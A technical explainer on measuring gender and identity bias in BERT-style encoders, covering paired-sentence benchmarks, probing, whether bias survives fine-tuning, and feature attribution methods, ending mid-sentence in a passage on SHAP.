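Word frequency might also help explain a result that puzzled Nadeem and colleagues. In a combination of BERT and two GPT-2 models, items about "mother" had a stereotype score of 77.8, but items about "Muslim" had only 46.6, a slight preference for the anti-stereotype, even though "terrorist" appeared in 20 per cent of the stereotyped options for "Muslim". If the hostile words were rarer than the alternatives, the test could miss a real association, so the 46.6 is weak reassurance for anyone auditing a comment filter.

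The difference in design can even reverse the order of two models.

| Test | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| StereoSet, single sentences, original scoring | 57.5 | 54.4 |
| StereoSet, single sentences, CrowS-Pairs scoring | 60.8 | 60.8 |

RoBERTa-large looks more biased than BERT-base in the first row and less biased in the second. The two models tie in the last row, where Nangia and colleagues applied their own scoring rule to StereoSet sentences. The rows use somewhat different items, so the scoring rule is probably not the only reason the ranking changes.

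Small samples add uncertainty to CrowS-Pairs scores. Only 262 of the pairs concern gender, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points if the pairs are independent. BERT-base scored 58.0 on them, which probably reflects a real preference for stereotypes. RoBERTa-large scored 57.3, which is far too close to rank the two models. For the 60 pairs about disability, the standard error is more than 6 points.

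### Recovering gender from the vectors

Tests of a model's predictions cannot show where an association is located inside the model. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) points out this limitation for StereoSet. Probing can help locate the association by training a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a property such as gender from the vectors at one layer. Klein and colleagues fitted a probe of this kind to their Dutch model.

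A probe's accuracy can overstate what a model learned in pre-training, because a probe with enough training data can learn a lot by itself. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, showed this with ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. They trained one probe to recover each word's part of speech and another to recover tags that they had assigned to words at random. At ELMo's lowest layer, the first probe got 93.7 per cent of the real tags right, and the second got 96.3 per cent of the random ones right. ELMo could not have learned the random tags in pre-training, so the second probe must have memorised which word had which tag.

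Their alternative, minimum description length probing, measures how much the vectors help someone transmit the labels. Imagine that a sender knows the gender of the person in each of 1,000 biographies, and a receiver has only the vectors. With no help from the vectors, each label takes one bit, so the full set takes 1,000 bits. The method that Voita and Titov call the online code reduces this total in stages:

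1. The sender transmits the first 100 labels at one bit each, for 100 bits. Both sides then train the same probe on these examples.
2. For the next 300 labels, each costs the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the right answer. If that probability is about 0.81, a label costs 0.3 bits, and the block costs 90.
3. Both sides retrain the probe on all 400 examples. If it now gives the right answer a probability of about 0.93, each of the last 600 labels costs 0.1 bits, and the block costs 60.

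The total is 250 bits, so the vectors compress the labels by a factor of 4. Suppose another model's vectors encode gender less clearly, and the probe needs more examples to find it. If each label in the second block takes 0.8 bits and everything else is unchanged, the total rises to 400 bits and the compression falls to 2.5, even though the probe is just as accurate at the end. In the ELMo experiment, one layer up, the gap in accuracy between real and random tags was less than 6 points, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits.

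A control is still necessary because gender can be partly recovered even from an untrained network. With random weights, the embedding layer still gives "she" and "he" different vectors, and some of that difference survives the layers above. Researchers therefore also probe a randomly initialised network of the same design. Compression is evidence that pre-training made gender easier to recover only if it exceeds the compression achieved on the untrained network.

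Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, applied this method to every layer of several encoders. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of 396,347 English biographies labelled with occupation and gender. (Their formula for compression has the ratio upside down, but their results follow the convention used here, in which a higher number means that gender is easier to recover.)

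In the tested models, the gender signal fell through the early layers and was lowest near the top, where the random twin's vectors gave clearly better compression than the trained model's. The signal then rose sharply and was strongest in the last layer, reaching 23.47 for BERT-base, or about 0.04 bits per biography. At the first layer, the signal was already high in BERT-large, but BERT-base showed almost no compression. RoBERTa-base had a weaker signal than either.

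Zakizadeh and Pilehvar interpret this as two phases: a model first abstracts away from gender and later reintroduces it. The rise in the top layers may have a simpler cause. BERT can choose between "he" and "she" for a hidden word only if its final vectors separate the two, whereas training doesn't directly require that separation in the middle layers.

They also conclude that larger models store more gender information, but their figures for BERT offer little support. BERT-large's last layer reached 23.08, slightly below BERT-base's, and BERT-large also scored closer to 50 on the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs (55.3, against 58.0 for BERT-base).

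### What a probe leaves open

Recovering gender from a vector does not show that the vector contains a stereotype. The gender labels in Bias in Bios come from the pronouns in each biography. If the text keeps those pronouns, a probe can recover gender without detecting any link between women and nursing, because the vectors encode that the biography contains "she". Any competent model of English should encode this.

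Other groups are much harder to recover. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (April 2026), Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer trained probes on the last layer of many models to identify groups in eight datasets. They measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Simple linear probes on BERT models scored 1.00 for gender in the biographies, but only 0.46 for the identity groups in Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and 0.15 in another hate-speech dataset. The low scores partly reflect rare groups and inconsistent labels, so they do not show that BERT encodes religion or ethnicity weakly. Still, the near-perfect result for gender is a poor guide to other attributes. More elaborate probes were no better overall, which supports the common practice of looking for a single direction in the vectors.

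The embedding layer could carry much of a model's bias even though it is at the very bottom of the network and the signal is strongest at the top. A probe shows where information is easy to read, which may be far from where it entered the network. For example, the embedding row for "plumber" might contain a male association that becomes easy to recover only after 12 layers have combined it with the rest of the sentence. Changing that row would then change the signal at the top.

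The choice of vector to probe also affects the result. The special token at the start of each text has the same embedding in every biography, so a probe that used only this token could not detect gender at the embedding layer, however strongly the embeddings of other words encoded it.

A strong signal also does not mean that the model uses it, as the earlier example of a tense classifier illustrates. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene, for example by altering the embedding rows and checking whether the output changes. The compression figures therefore do not show whether the embedding layer plays a large role.

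### How reliable the scores are

The most basic objection to paired-sentence tests is that they contain flawed items. Delobelle and colleagues report that a 2021 review by Blodgett and colleagues found many ambiguities and other data problems in StereoSet and also criticized CrowS-Pairs. Some flaws are easy to spot in the CrowS-Pairs examples that Nangia and colleagues print. One pair contrasts "People from the Middle East" with "People from the Canada". Because both sentences contain "the", the scoring rule hides it and has the model predict it, and "the" is very unlikely before "Canada". The grammatical error therefore lowers the score of the less stereotyped sentence and makes the model look biased. Another pair contrasts mentally ill people with white people, who are not the corresponding advantaged group.

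Nangia and colleagues reply that their data are at least better than StereoSet's. New annotators checked 100 items from each set and judged 80 per cent of the CrowS-Pairs items valid, against 62 per cent for StereoSet. Invalid items can also hide bias. If their errors favour each sentence in a pair equally often, they pull the score toward 50 and make a biased model look fairer. Errors like "the Canada" are more worrying because they push the score in one direction.

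The order in which workers wrote each pair could have a similar effect. In 85.5 per cent of CrowS-Pairs items, the worker wrote the stereotyped sentence first and then edited it to make the other. A model that merely favours original sentences over edited copies would therefore score above 50. In the remaining 218 pairs, the edited copy is the stereotyped sentence, so the same preference would lower the score. RoBERTa-large scored 66.3 on the larger group and 51.4 on the smaller, while BERT-base scored 61.1 and 56.9. Averaging each model's two scores cancels a preference for originals and gives 58.9 for RoBERTa-large and 59.0 for BERT-base. The adjustment is rough because the two groups differ in other ways, but it makes the models' scores almost equal and leaves both clearly above 50.

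Researchers who write their own templates avoid these errors, but their results can depend on the wording they choose. Delobelle and colleagues tested templates meant to carry no meaning of their own, such as "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", to see whether a set of professions that looked biased in one also looked biased in the others. Agreement between templates was often weak and sometimes negative when they used BERT's summary vector for the whole sentence. It improved when they used the vector of the inserted word, as Tan and Celis had proposed.

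*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) raises a more fundamental objection to vector tests. It calls a single bias value for a model like BERT a "type error" because a word's vector depends on the sentence it appears in. One remedy it proposes is to average a word's vectors over all its occurrences in a corpus, though it acknowledges that this may distort the associations. For pronoun ranking, an auditor can instead run many templates and report the average score and the spread.

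Delobelle and colleagues also found that many measures disagree with each other, and they advise against those based on vectors. Some disagreement is expected because the measures test different things. The evidence for any further disagreement is limited because they compared the measures on only five models. With five data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so measures that are related could still show a weak correlation. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 models and found that upstream measures do not necessarily correlate with downstream ones either.

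### Choosing a measure

Pronoun ranking suits specific questions about gender. For example, a recruitment site could use it to check whether a model associates "surgeon" with men before adopting the model. The auditor should report the raw probabilities as well as the corrected score, because a model that assigns "he" a higher probability than "she" everywhere can have a corrected score of zero for every job.

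Paired sentences are better for comparing a model with a modified version of itself, or for studying groups that pronouns do not identify. The published sets of pairs are specific to the United States, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that short, isolated pairs miss bias that depends on wider context. For a comment filter, it would be more informative to write several hundred pairs in the style of real comments, swap only the identity terms, and read the pairs with the largest differences.

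These procedures should carry over to ModernBERT, EuroBERT and UltraBERT, which also predict hidden words. StereoSet's two-sentence items are an exception for ModernBERT, because they rely on BERT's second training task, judging whether one sentence follows another. Nadeem and colleagues had to train that component for RoBERTa, so RoBERTa's score partly reflects this added training. ModernELECTRA mainly detects replaced words. An auditor could insert "he" and "she" in turn and compare the model's estimated probability that each is a replacement, but those scores would not be comparable with BERT's.

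Probing is the right choice when a developer plans to freeze the encoder and needs to know what information a new classification layer will receive. For a recruitment tool, the developer should first remove pronouns, names and other gendered words from the biographies. If a probe can still recover gender much better from the encoder than from a randomly initialized copy, the classification layer will also have access to gender, although it may learn to ignore it.

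## Testing whether the associations survive fine-tuning

A biased encoder does not have to produce a biased classifier, because fine-tuning changes the weights and the labelled examples introduce their own patterns. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the idea that the associations survive fine-tuning. In its strong form, stereotypes learned in pre-training persist through fine-tuning and cause harm on the task. In its weaker form, the pre-trained model mostly determines how much harm the classifier does. If either form is true, reducing bias in the encoder will reduce bias in the classifier.

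Steed and colleagues tested this prediction with about 60 versions of RoBERTa-base. They changed either the encoder or the task data, fine-tuned the model, and checked whether its errors still affected the same groups.

### Two tasks and two error rates

In the first task, the classifier assigned each biography from Bias in Bios to one of 28 occupations. The researchers used a version with over 400,000 biographies and no pronouns, so the classifier could infer gender only from other words, such as "mother".

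Steed and colleagues measured downstream bias with the true positive rate, the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier labels correctly. Suppose it recognises 780 of 1,000 male surgeons and 600 of 1,000 female surgeons, giving rates of 0.78 and 0.60. They divide the women's rate by the men's, which gives 0.77 here, whereas researchers often use the difference and call it a gap. The counts are invented, but they match the paper's finding that RoBERTa was 1.3 times as likely to recognise male surgeons as female surgeons. For upstream bias, they used pronoun ranking with five sentence templates.

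The second task is to detect toxic comments in a set of just under 130,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Human annotators had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave the discussion. Steed and colleagues tracked 50 identity terms, including "gay" and "Muslim".

The measure here is the false positive rate, the share of harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flags as toxic. If a classifier flags 2 per cent of all harmless comments but 30 per cent of those that mention "gay", the ratio for that term is 15. The formula printed in the paper instead gives the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses. This is probably a misprint, because the surrounding text and examples all concern harmless comments.

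To measure upstream bias for the same terms, the researchers had RoBERTa fill in the blank in sentences about, for instance, a Muslim friend. They used a sentiment classifier to score how negative the 20 most likely words were.

### Changing the encoder before fine-tuning

In the most drastic change, the researchers skipped pre-training and fine-tuned a network with random weights. In other versions, they added random noise to every number in the embedding layer. They also applied SentDebias at strengths of up to 50 times the normal setting. This method estimates the directions in which gendered vectors differ and subtracts each vector's component along them.

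The table gives the correlation between each altered model's bias pattern and that of the ordinary pre-trained model, across occupations or identity terms. A value of 1 means the two patterns have the same shape.

| Change to the encoder | Biographies, upstream | Biographies, downstream | Comments, upstream | Comments, downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
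| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias at 50 times strength | 0.87 | 0.96 | not reported | not reported |

A network with random weights lacks the upstream pattern, as expected, but after fine-tuning on the biographies it has almost the same pattern of errors as the pre-trained network. Pre-training is therefore not necessary for the bias in this task. In the uniform noise test, by contrast, the upstream pattern stays nearly intact, while the downstream pattern changes more than in any other biography test. In both tests, the upstream score would have been a poor predictor of the classifier's bias.

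A correlation shows whether two sets of biases follow the same pattern, but not whether they are the same size. If an intervention halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. Steed and colleagues therefore also looked at the size of the biases. In the biographies, the advantage of male surgeons stayed at about 1.3 no matter how strongly the researchers applied SentDebias. In the comments, skipping pre-training or adding noise modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and may have grown.

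Without pre-training, accuracy also fell much further on the comments than on the biographies. On the biographies, it fell from 86.3 to 80.4 per cent, so the comparison is between two usable classifiers. On the comments, it fell from 94.3 to 67.4 per cent. Few developers would deploy a filter this inaccurate, and its false alarms may have causes that a better filter would not share.

Female surgeons' biographies may differ in content from male surgeons', which could explain the stability in the biographies without a stereotype in any weights. For example, the women's biographies may say more about teaching and less about operations. A classifier that learned to look for operations would then miss more of the women, whatever encoder it started from. The 0.93 shows that the bias can arise without pre-training, but not which feature of the task data produces it.

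### Separating the two sources with a regression

In the unmodified model, upstream and downstream bias are correlated, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected a common cause. If most nurses are women in the pre-training corpus and also in the biographies, both measures will lean the same way even if nothing passes from one to the other. They tested this with a regression of the form

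ln(true positive ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of "she" biographies

with further terms for the sentence template and, where they pooled several models, for the model version. They took the strong hypothesis to predict that β₁ would be statistically significant and larger than β₂. For the comments, the outcome was the false positive measure, and the share of a term's mentions that were toxic replaced the share of "she" biographies.

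Across all the pre-trained versions, a reduction of 0.3 in an occupation's upstream lean toward "she" went with an increase of only 0.5 per cent in the true positive ratio, and this was in the opposite direction to the hypothesis. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of an occupation's biographies that use "she" went with a 6.5 per cent increase in the ratio. For the comments, a one-standard-deviation increase in negative sentiment went with a 3.7 per cent increase in false positives, and a ten-point increase in toxic mentions went with a 6.3 per cent increase.

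Steed and colleagues conclude that bias in the task data explains most of the link between upstream and downstream bias. Their figures for the unmodified model support this for the biographies but not for the comments.

| Task | β₁ with upstream bias alone | β₁ after adding the task data | Variation explained, upstream alone | Variation explained, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.043 | −0.068 | 3% | 50% |
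| Comments | 0.569 | 0.568 | 7% | 29% |

If the task data were the common cause, adding it to the regression should shrink β₁. In the biographies, the coefficient changes sign, so none of the expected relationship is left. In the comments, it barely changes, and the toxic share improves the prediction without explaining the effect of upstream sentiment. A second upstream measure gave a result in between, with β₁ falling from 0.40 to 0.29 and no longer clearly different from zero, though that test had only 50 data points.

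The regressions also look more precise than they are. The 140 data points for the unmodified biography model are 28 occupations repeated over five templates, and each occupation has the same downstream value in all five. Measurement error could also inflate the apparent effect of the task data. The "she" biographies in a dataset can be counted exactly, but pronoun ranking is a noisy measure of what a model has learned. Noise in a predictor usually pulls its coefficient toward zero, and a correlated predictor with less noise can absorb part of its effect.

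### Changing the task data

To test whether correcting the task data reduces bias, Steed and colleagues first balanced the biographies by discarding those of the more common gender in each occupation until women and men were equal in number. The bias pattern barely changed, correlating at 0.94 with the original. Balancing the counts leaves each biography's wording unchanged, so any difference in how people describe female and male surgeons remains.

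In the comment dataset, they deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term, so that none of these words appeared in the classifier's fine-tuning data. They ran this test on both the pre-trained model and one trained from scratch. The table again gives correlations with the ordinary model's bias pattern.

| Model | Comments with identity terms kept | Comments with identity terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
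| Pre-trained | 1 (the reference) | 0.93 |
| Trained from scratch | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Pre-training and the labelled task data can each produce much of the pattern on their own. The pre-trained model still shows it when fine-tuned without any labelled examples of the words, and the model trained from scratch learns a good part of it from the labelled examples. The pattern disappears only when both sources are removed. Steed and colleagues add that a few mentions of a term like "gay" in the task data were enough to give the model trained from scratch the same biases.

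Experiments that remove a single source are therefore easy to misread. A researcher who removes only pre-training might conclude that pre-training is harmless, and one who deletes only the identity terms might conclude the same about the task data. In both cases, the remaining source can make up for the one removed. For the same reason, a developer who cleans only one source may see little improvement even though the cleaning worked as intended.

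The pattern in the model trained from scratch also vanished (correlation of −0.11) when the researchers deleted only the toxic comments that mention the terms. In the pre-trained model, the correlation was 0.99 after the same deletion.

### How a word can keep its association without appearing in the task data

Steed and colleagues speculate that RoBERTa's handling of the missing terms depends on how they were used in the pre-training corpus. The fine-tuning procedure suggests one way this could happen, derived below, but they did not measure it.

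Let E be the embedding row for a token, L the classifier's loss on a batch of examples, and xᵢ the vector that enters the network at position i. The row affects the loss only at positions where its token occurs, so its gradient is

∂L/∂E = sum of ∂L/∂xᵢ over all positions i that hold the token

If "gay" never occurs in the fine-tuning data, its row in the embedding table has a zero gradient at every step, so the fine-tuning loss does not change it. In pre-training, BERT and RoBERTa also use the embedding table to score candidates for each masked word, which gives every row a gradient each time. A classifier does not score candidate words, so its fine-tuning gives no gradient to the rows of absent words.

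The row can still shrink a little. Many developers use weight decay, which multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 at each step. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, fine-tuned BERT on the same two tasks with a weight decay of 0.01 and about 24,000 steps. Suppose the learning rate peaks at 0.00002, a common choice, and averages half of that. The total shrinkage is then about

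24,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 = 0.0024

The row ends up about a quarter of one per cent shorter and points in exactly the same direction.

Fine-tuning does change the layers above the embedding matrix, but they process whatever vector they receive. Suppose a toxicity filter starts a neutral sentence at log-odds of −2 for "toxic", and an insult that is common in the task data adds 5. If people on the web often use "gay" as an insult, pre-training may have placed its row near those of other insults, so say it adds 3. The log-odds become 1, which is a 73 per cent probability of being toxic. In a model trained from scratch, the row for "gay" is still random and on average adds nothing, so the probability stays at 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Steed and colleagues did find that their model labelled a text consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic.

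This would explain the drop from 0.93 to 0.09. Fine-tuning leaves the rows for the identity terms unchanged in both models. In one model, these rows contain associations from the pre-training corpus. In the other they are random, so each term's score shifts by chance and the resulting pattern doesn't match anything.

This mechanism cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers deleted only the toxic mentions, "gay" still appeared in harmless comments, so its row received gradients, yet the pre-trained model's pattern was almost unchanged. Perhaps the terms were too rare for a short fine-tuning run to move their rows far. Or false positives may have fallen for all the terms together, which a correlation would not detect. Words split into several tokens also complicate the explanation, because each token can receive gradients from other words that contain it.

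A more direct test would be to replace only the identity terms' embeddings in the pre-trained model with random vectors, delete the terms from the task data, and then fine-tune. If the bias pattern disappeared, the embedding layer would be the main carrier of the bias. If it survived, the attention layers would have to be reconstructing the association from the surrounding words. Steed and colleagues added noise to the embeddings and deleted comments, but they report no experiment that combines the two.

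### A repetition with BERT

Baksi and colleagues, who work on model risk at Wells Fargo, repeated most of these experiments with BERT-base. Downstream bias again stayed about the same when they removed pre-training or added noise, and the task data had larger regression coefficients than upstream bias. They print the same mistaken formula for the false positive rate. The repetition shows that the result does not depend on RoBERTa, but it is not fully independent because it uses the same datasets and nearly the same design.

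They then searched the biographies for words that still reveal gender after the pronouns are removed. They computed a vector for every word by concatenating the outputs of BERT's last four layers, and picked out frequent words whose vectors were close to those of "he" or "she". After checking by hand that the words were related to gender, they deleted the top 75 from the biographies and fine-tuned again. This time the bias moved toward zero for every occupation in the pre-trained model, and almost none was left in the model without pre-training.

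A search that needed less computation gave similar results. Baksi and colleagues used word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, to score words by how far their vectors pointed in a female direction. From the average score of the words in a biography, they could identify the subject's gender with 96 per cent accuracy. Deleting the high-scoring words reduced bias about as much as deleting the 75 words had.

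These results make it less likely that the gap comes only from differences in professional content, because deleting gendered words would then have changed the gap little. Those differences could still explain the part of the gap that remained. Some of the deleted words may also have carried information about the job, so a developer who copies the method should check accuracy for each occupation before and after the deletion.

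The study's abstract is hard to reconcile with its results. It states that once a model is pre-trained, even slight changes to co-occurrence rates in the task data significantly affect its bias. But when Baksi and colleagues balanced the number of women and men in each occupation, which changes those rates a great deal, the bias of pre-trained BERT stayed the same. Their introduction also states that such changes work only without pre-training. Only the deletion of proxy words supports the abstract, and removing 75 words entirely is more than a slight change to co-occurrence rates.

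Deleting words from the biographies worked, but deleting comments with identity terms did not help the pre-trained model in either study. The likely reason is a difference in the test data. Baksi and colleagues appear to have removed the proxy words from the whole biography dataset, including the test set. In the comment task, only the training examples lacked the identity terms. The test comments still contained "gay", and the pre-trained model still had a vector for it. A recruitment site can strip gendered words from every biography before classifying it, but a moderation filter that removed identity terms from users' comments would have trouble recognising abuse aimed at those groups.

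### Gender in the vectors after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may remove an association or merely stop the classifier from using it, and error rates cannot show which. To test this, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar repeated their probing measurements on BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base after fine-tuning each on the 28 occupations for five passes through the data. Gender became much harder to recover from the vectors, especially in the last layers, where it had been easiest to recover. In many cases the compression was even lower than in networks given the same fine-tuning from random weights.

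This makes sense because classifying occupations, unlike predicting masked words, does not require distinguishing "he" from "she". Fine-tuning can therefore replace gender information in the vectors with features that separate surgeons from dentists.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that much of the remaining bias may therefore come from the new classification layer and not from the encoder. That cannot be quite right, because this layer must give the same answer to any two biographies with the same vector. If it treats female and male surgeons differently, their vectors must differ. Even when the compression figure is low, the vectors may still encode gender in a form that a probe needs many examples to learn, or they may reflect differences in content that correlate with gender.

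Some gender information will also remain in any accurate classifier. If nine in ten nurses in the data are women, a probe can guess a nurse's gender correctly nine times in ten from a vector that encodes only "nurse". To test whether any other gender information remains, an auditor should run the probe separately within each occupation.

Steed and colleagues found other signs that fine-tuning overwrites associations when they repeated the pronoun ranking test on RoBERTa after fine-tuning it on the biographies. The new scores tracked the share of women in each occupation in the task data. When the regression controlled for that share, the original upstream scores had no detectable effect (coefficient 0.05, standard error 0.58). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because fine-tuning a classifier does not train the part of the model that predicts hidden words, and that part's output may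 become unreliable when the layers beneath it change. But the result fits the embedding derivation. Fine-tuning has many chances to revise the associations of job titles and ordinary vocabulary, which occur throughout the biographies, but no chance to revise those of the deleted identity terms.

### Why upstream and downstream scores often disagree

Many developers hope to avoid this work by choosing the encoder with the lowest bias score. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether such scores predict bias in applications. They trained hundreds of models on two tasks: detecting hate speech in English and Spanish, and identifying whom English pronouns refer to. They made some word vectors less stereotyped and others more so to get a wide range of bias levels. The Word Embedding Association Test correlated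 moderately well with the gap in error rates in a handful of conditions, but in most the correlation was absent or negative.

The researchers used word2vec and fastText, both much simpler than BERT, and kept the vectors frozen while training the classifier. The weak correlations therefore can't be due to fine-tuning overwriting the vectors. They argue that a relationship missing in simple models is unlikely to appear in more complex ones, but this is a conjecture.

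A mismatch between the tests may be a better explanation. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that one of the upstream tests compared mathematics with the arts, while the pronoun task was about jobs such as physician and secretary. A model can have one stereotype without the other. When they reran the analysis with upstream word lists drawn from the downstream test data, some downstream measures showed moderate to high correlations with upstream bias, while others still showed little or none.

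Computing upstream and downstream measures on the same dataset can also make their correlation look more general than it is. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a probing-based upstream measure that had correlated strongly with several downstream measures computed on the same dataset. When the study computed the upstream measure on a different set of sentences about gender and jobs, the squared correlation fell to 0.025, which means the measure explained almost none of the downstream variation. A developer therefore can't assume that a published upstream score will predict errors on a particular recruitment site's texts.

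These results don't settle the bias transfer hypothesis. A correlation can be weak because a measure is poor, even when bias does transfer, or strong because both measures share a cause. Experiments that change one source of bias at a time, such as by deleting identity terms, are more informative.

### Generative models that people prompt or align

Results for generative models look quite different at first. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) asked four models with between 7 and 70 billion weights which of two workers a pronoun referred to, in sentences where the grammar sometimes left this open. They measured bias for 40 occupations, first from the probabilities the model gave to each continuation and then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or above in every model. For one of the models, the correlation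 stayed at 0.90 or above when they added up to 100 worked examples to the prompt, including examples chosen to contradict the stereotypes.

This does not contradict the results for encoders, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged and so does not overwrite the association. The study also used the same sentences and the same bias measure on both sides of the comparison, which tends to produce higher correlations than the mismatched tests of earlier work. Sivakumar and colleagues state that they demonstrate a correlation, not a cause. For other groups, the correlations were sometimes much lower, as low as 0.69 for religion and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

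One of their comparisons does involve changed weights, because two of the models were available both before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The bias patterns before and after tuning had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98, and the average size of the bias fell slightly, from 40.9 to 34.1 per cent in one model and from 30.9 to 29.5 per cent in the other. Instruction tuning covers a broad mix of requests, so it may change the vectors for particular jobs less than training on thousands of labelled biographies does.

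Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, fine-tuned three generative models on more than 12,000 examples to reduce gender bias. They had the models continue neutral sentences such as "My friend is an electrician" and scored the continuations from −1 (all described a man) to 1 (all described a woman). In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score for electricians moved from −0.90 to −0.17, but the model's internal vectors for different jobs still spread out along a gender direction more than chance would predict. When the researchers asked the model to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s, the strong bias returned. That prompt asks for stereotypes, however, so the result could simply reflect what the model learned about history.

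A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Bouchouchi and colleagues removed the gender direction from the model's vectors as it generated text. This cut the bias across professions from 0.44 to 0.08 before fine-tuning, and from 0.39 to 0.11 when the fine-tuned model was given the 1950s prompt. The model was evidently using the encoded associations, not merely storing them. Fine-tuning reduced bias in short reading exercises for English learners but not in bedtime stories.

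For an encoder, the nearest equivalent would be a classifier that passes a fairness test on one set of biographies but fails on biographies written in another style. The Llama result is a reason to test encoders for this, but it does not show that it happens in them. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found a large drop in encoded gender, whereas Bouchouchi and colleagues found a small one, possibly because the tasks differed. An occupation classifier can discard gender altogether, but a model that writes stories still needs gender information to choose pronouns.

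The task data do not always account for the changes either. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed OLMo 3, a model with public training data, through three stages of training after pre-training. They prompted it for stories about workers without mentioning the workers' gender. After the first stage, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times those of the pre-trained model, and after the last they were 3.14 times. Yet in the data for the first stage, most of the 15 occupations studied appeared mainly with men, and female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7 per cent overall. Counts of women and men in the tuning data would therefore not have predicted the size of the shift or, for most of these occupations, its direction. The differences between occupations that the model had learned in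 pre-training persisted through all three stages.

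## Computing feature attributions and reading them for bias

Probes and error rates describe a classifier over a whole dataset, while a feature attribution describes a single prediction. Attribution methods define a word's contribution differently, so two methods can give the same word very different scores in the same model.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Attribution scores are hard to check in a model with 110 million weights, so this example uses a classifier with two. It has vectors for only three words and ignores all others: "she" is (1, 0), "he" is (−1, 0) and "kitchen" is (0.4, 0.9). To classify a sentence, it adds up the vectors and multiplies the sum by the weights (1, 0), which keeps the first number and discards the second. A positive result means "female" and a negative one means "male". The 0.4 in "kitchen" represents an association learned in pre-training.

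"She prepares dinner in the kitchen" scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and the same sentence with "he" scores −1 + 0.4 = −0.6. Both labels are correct, so a test on these two sentences would show no errors. But a text that contains "he" once and "kitchen" three times scores −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, so the classifier labels it female.

Suppose the developer now changes "kitchen" to (0, 0.9). The two sentences get 1 and −1, so their labels stay the same, and the error on the third text disappears. Accuracy on the two sentences is the same for the old and new versions, but an attribution might show the difference.

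### Scores from gradients

Saliency measures how strongly the output f reacts when a token's vector changes slightly. That reaction is the gradient, which has one number for each number in the vector. Most versions take the gradient's length as the score:

sᵢ = ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖

In the small classifier, the gradient is (1, 0) for every token because the same weights apply to every vector. "She" and "kitchen" therefore both score 1, before and after the developer's change. Saliency doesn't reflect the change because its formula doesn't include the token's own vector.

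Input times gradient does include it:

sᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

"She" now scores 1 and "kitchen" 0.4, which is 29 per cent of the total. After the change, "kitchen" scores 0.

Both methods fail where the output has levelled off. If the classifier caps its result at 1, the female sentence sits above the cap, and small changes to either word do nothing. Every gradient is zero, so no word gets any credit for a confident prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this. The method starts from a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

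sᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

Software approximates the integral with a fixed number of steps, often 100 or more. With a baseline of zeros, the capped classifier's output rises steadily and reaches the cap 71 per cent of the way along (1/1.4). The gradient is (1, 0) up to that point and zero afterwards, so its average is (0.71, 0). "She" gets 0.71 and "kitchen" 0.29. The scores add up to 1, the output for the sentence minus the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

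### Scores from removing words

LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words removed, runs each copy through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

Here zᵢ is 1 if the copy still contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, and φᵢ is the word's score. Copies closer to the original usually get more weight in the fit.

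Only two words in the female sentence matter, so it has only four different copies. The capped classifier gives 1 for both words, 1 for "she" alone, 0.4 for "kitchen" alone and 0 for neither. If all four count equally, the best fit gives "she" 0.8 and "kitchen" 0.2, with φ₀ at 0.1. The formula misses each output by 0.1 because adding separate word scores can't reproduce the cap.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output when word i arrives. For d words, this average is

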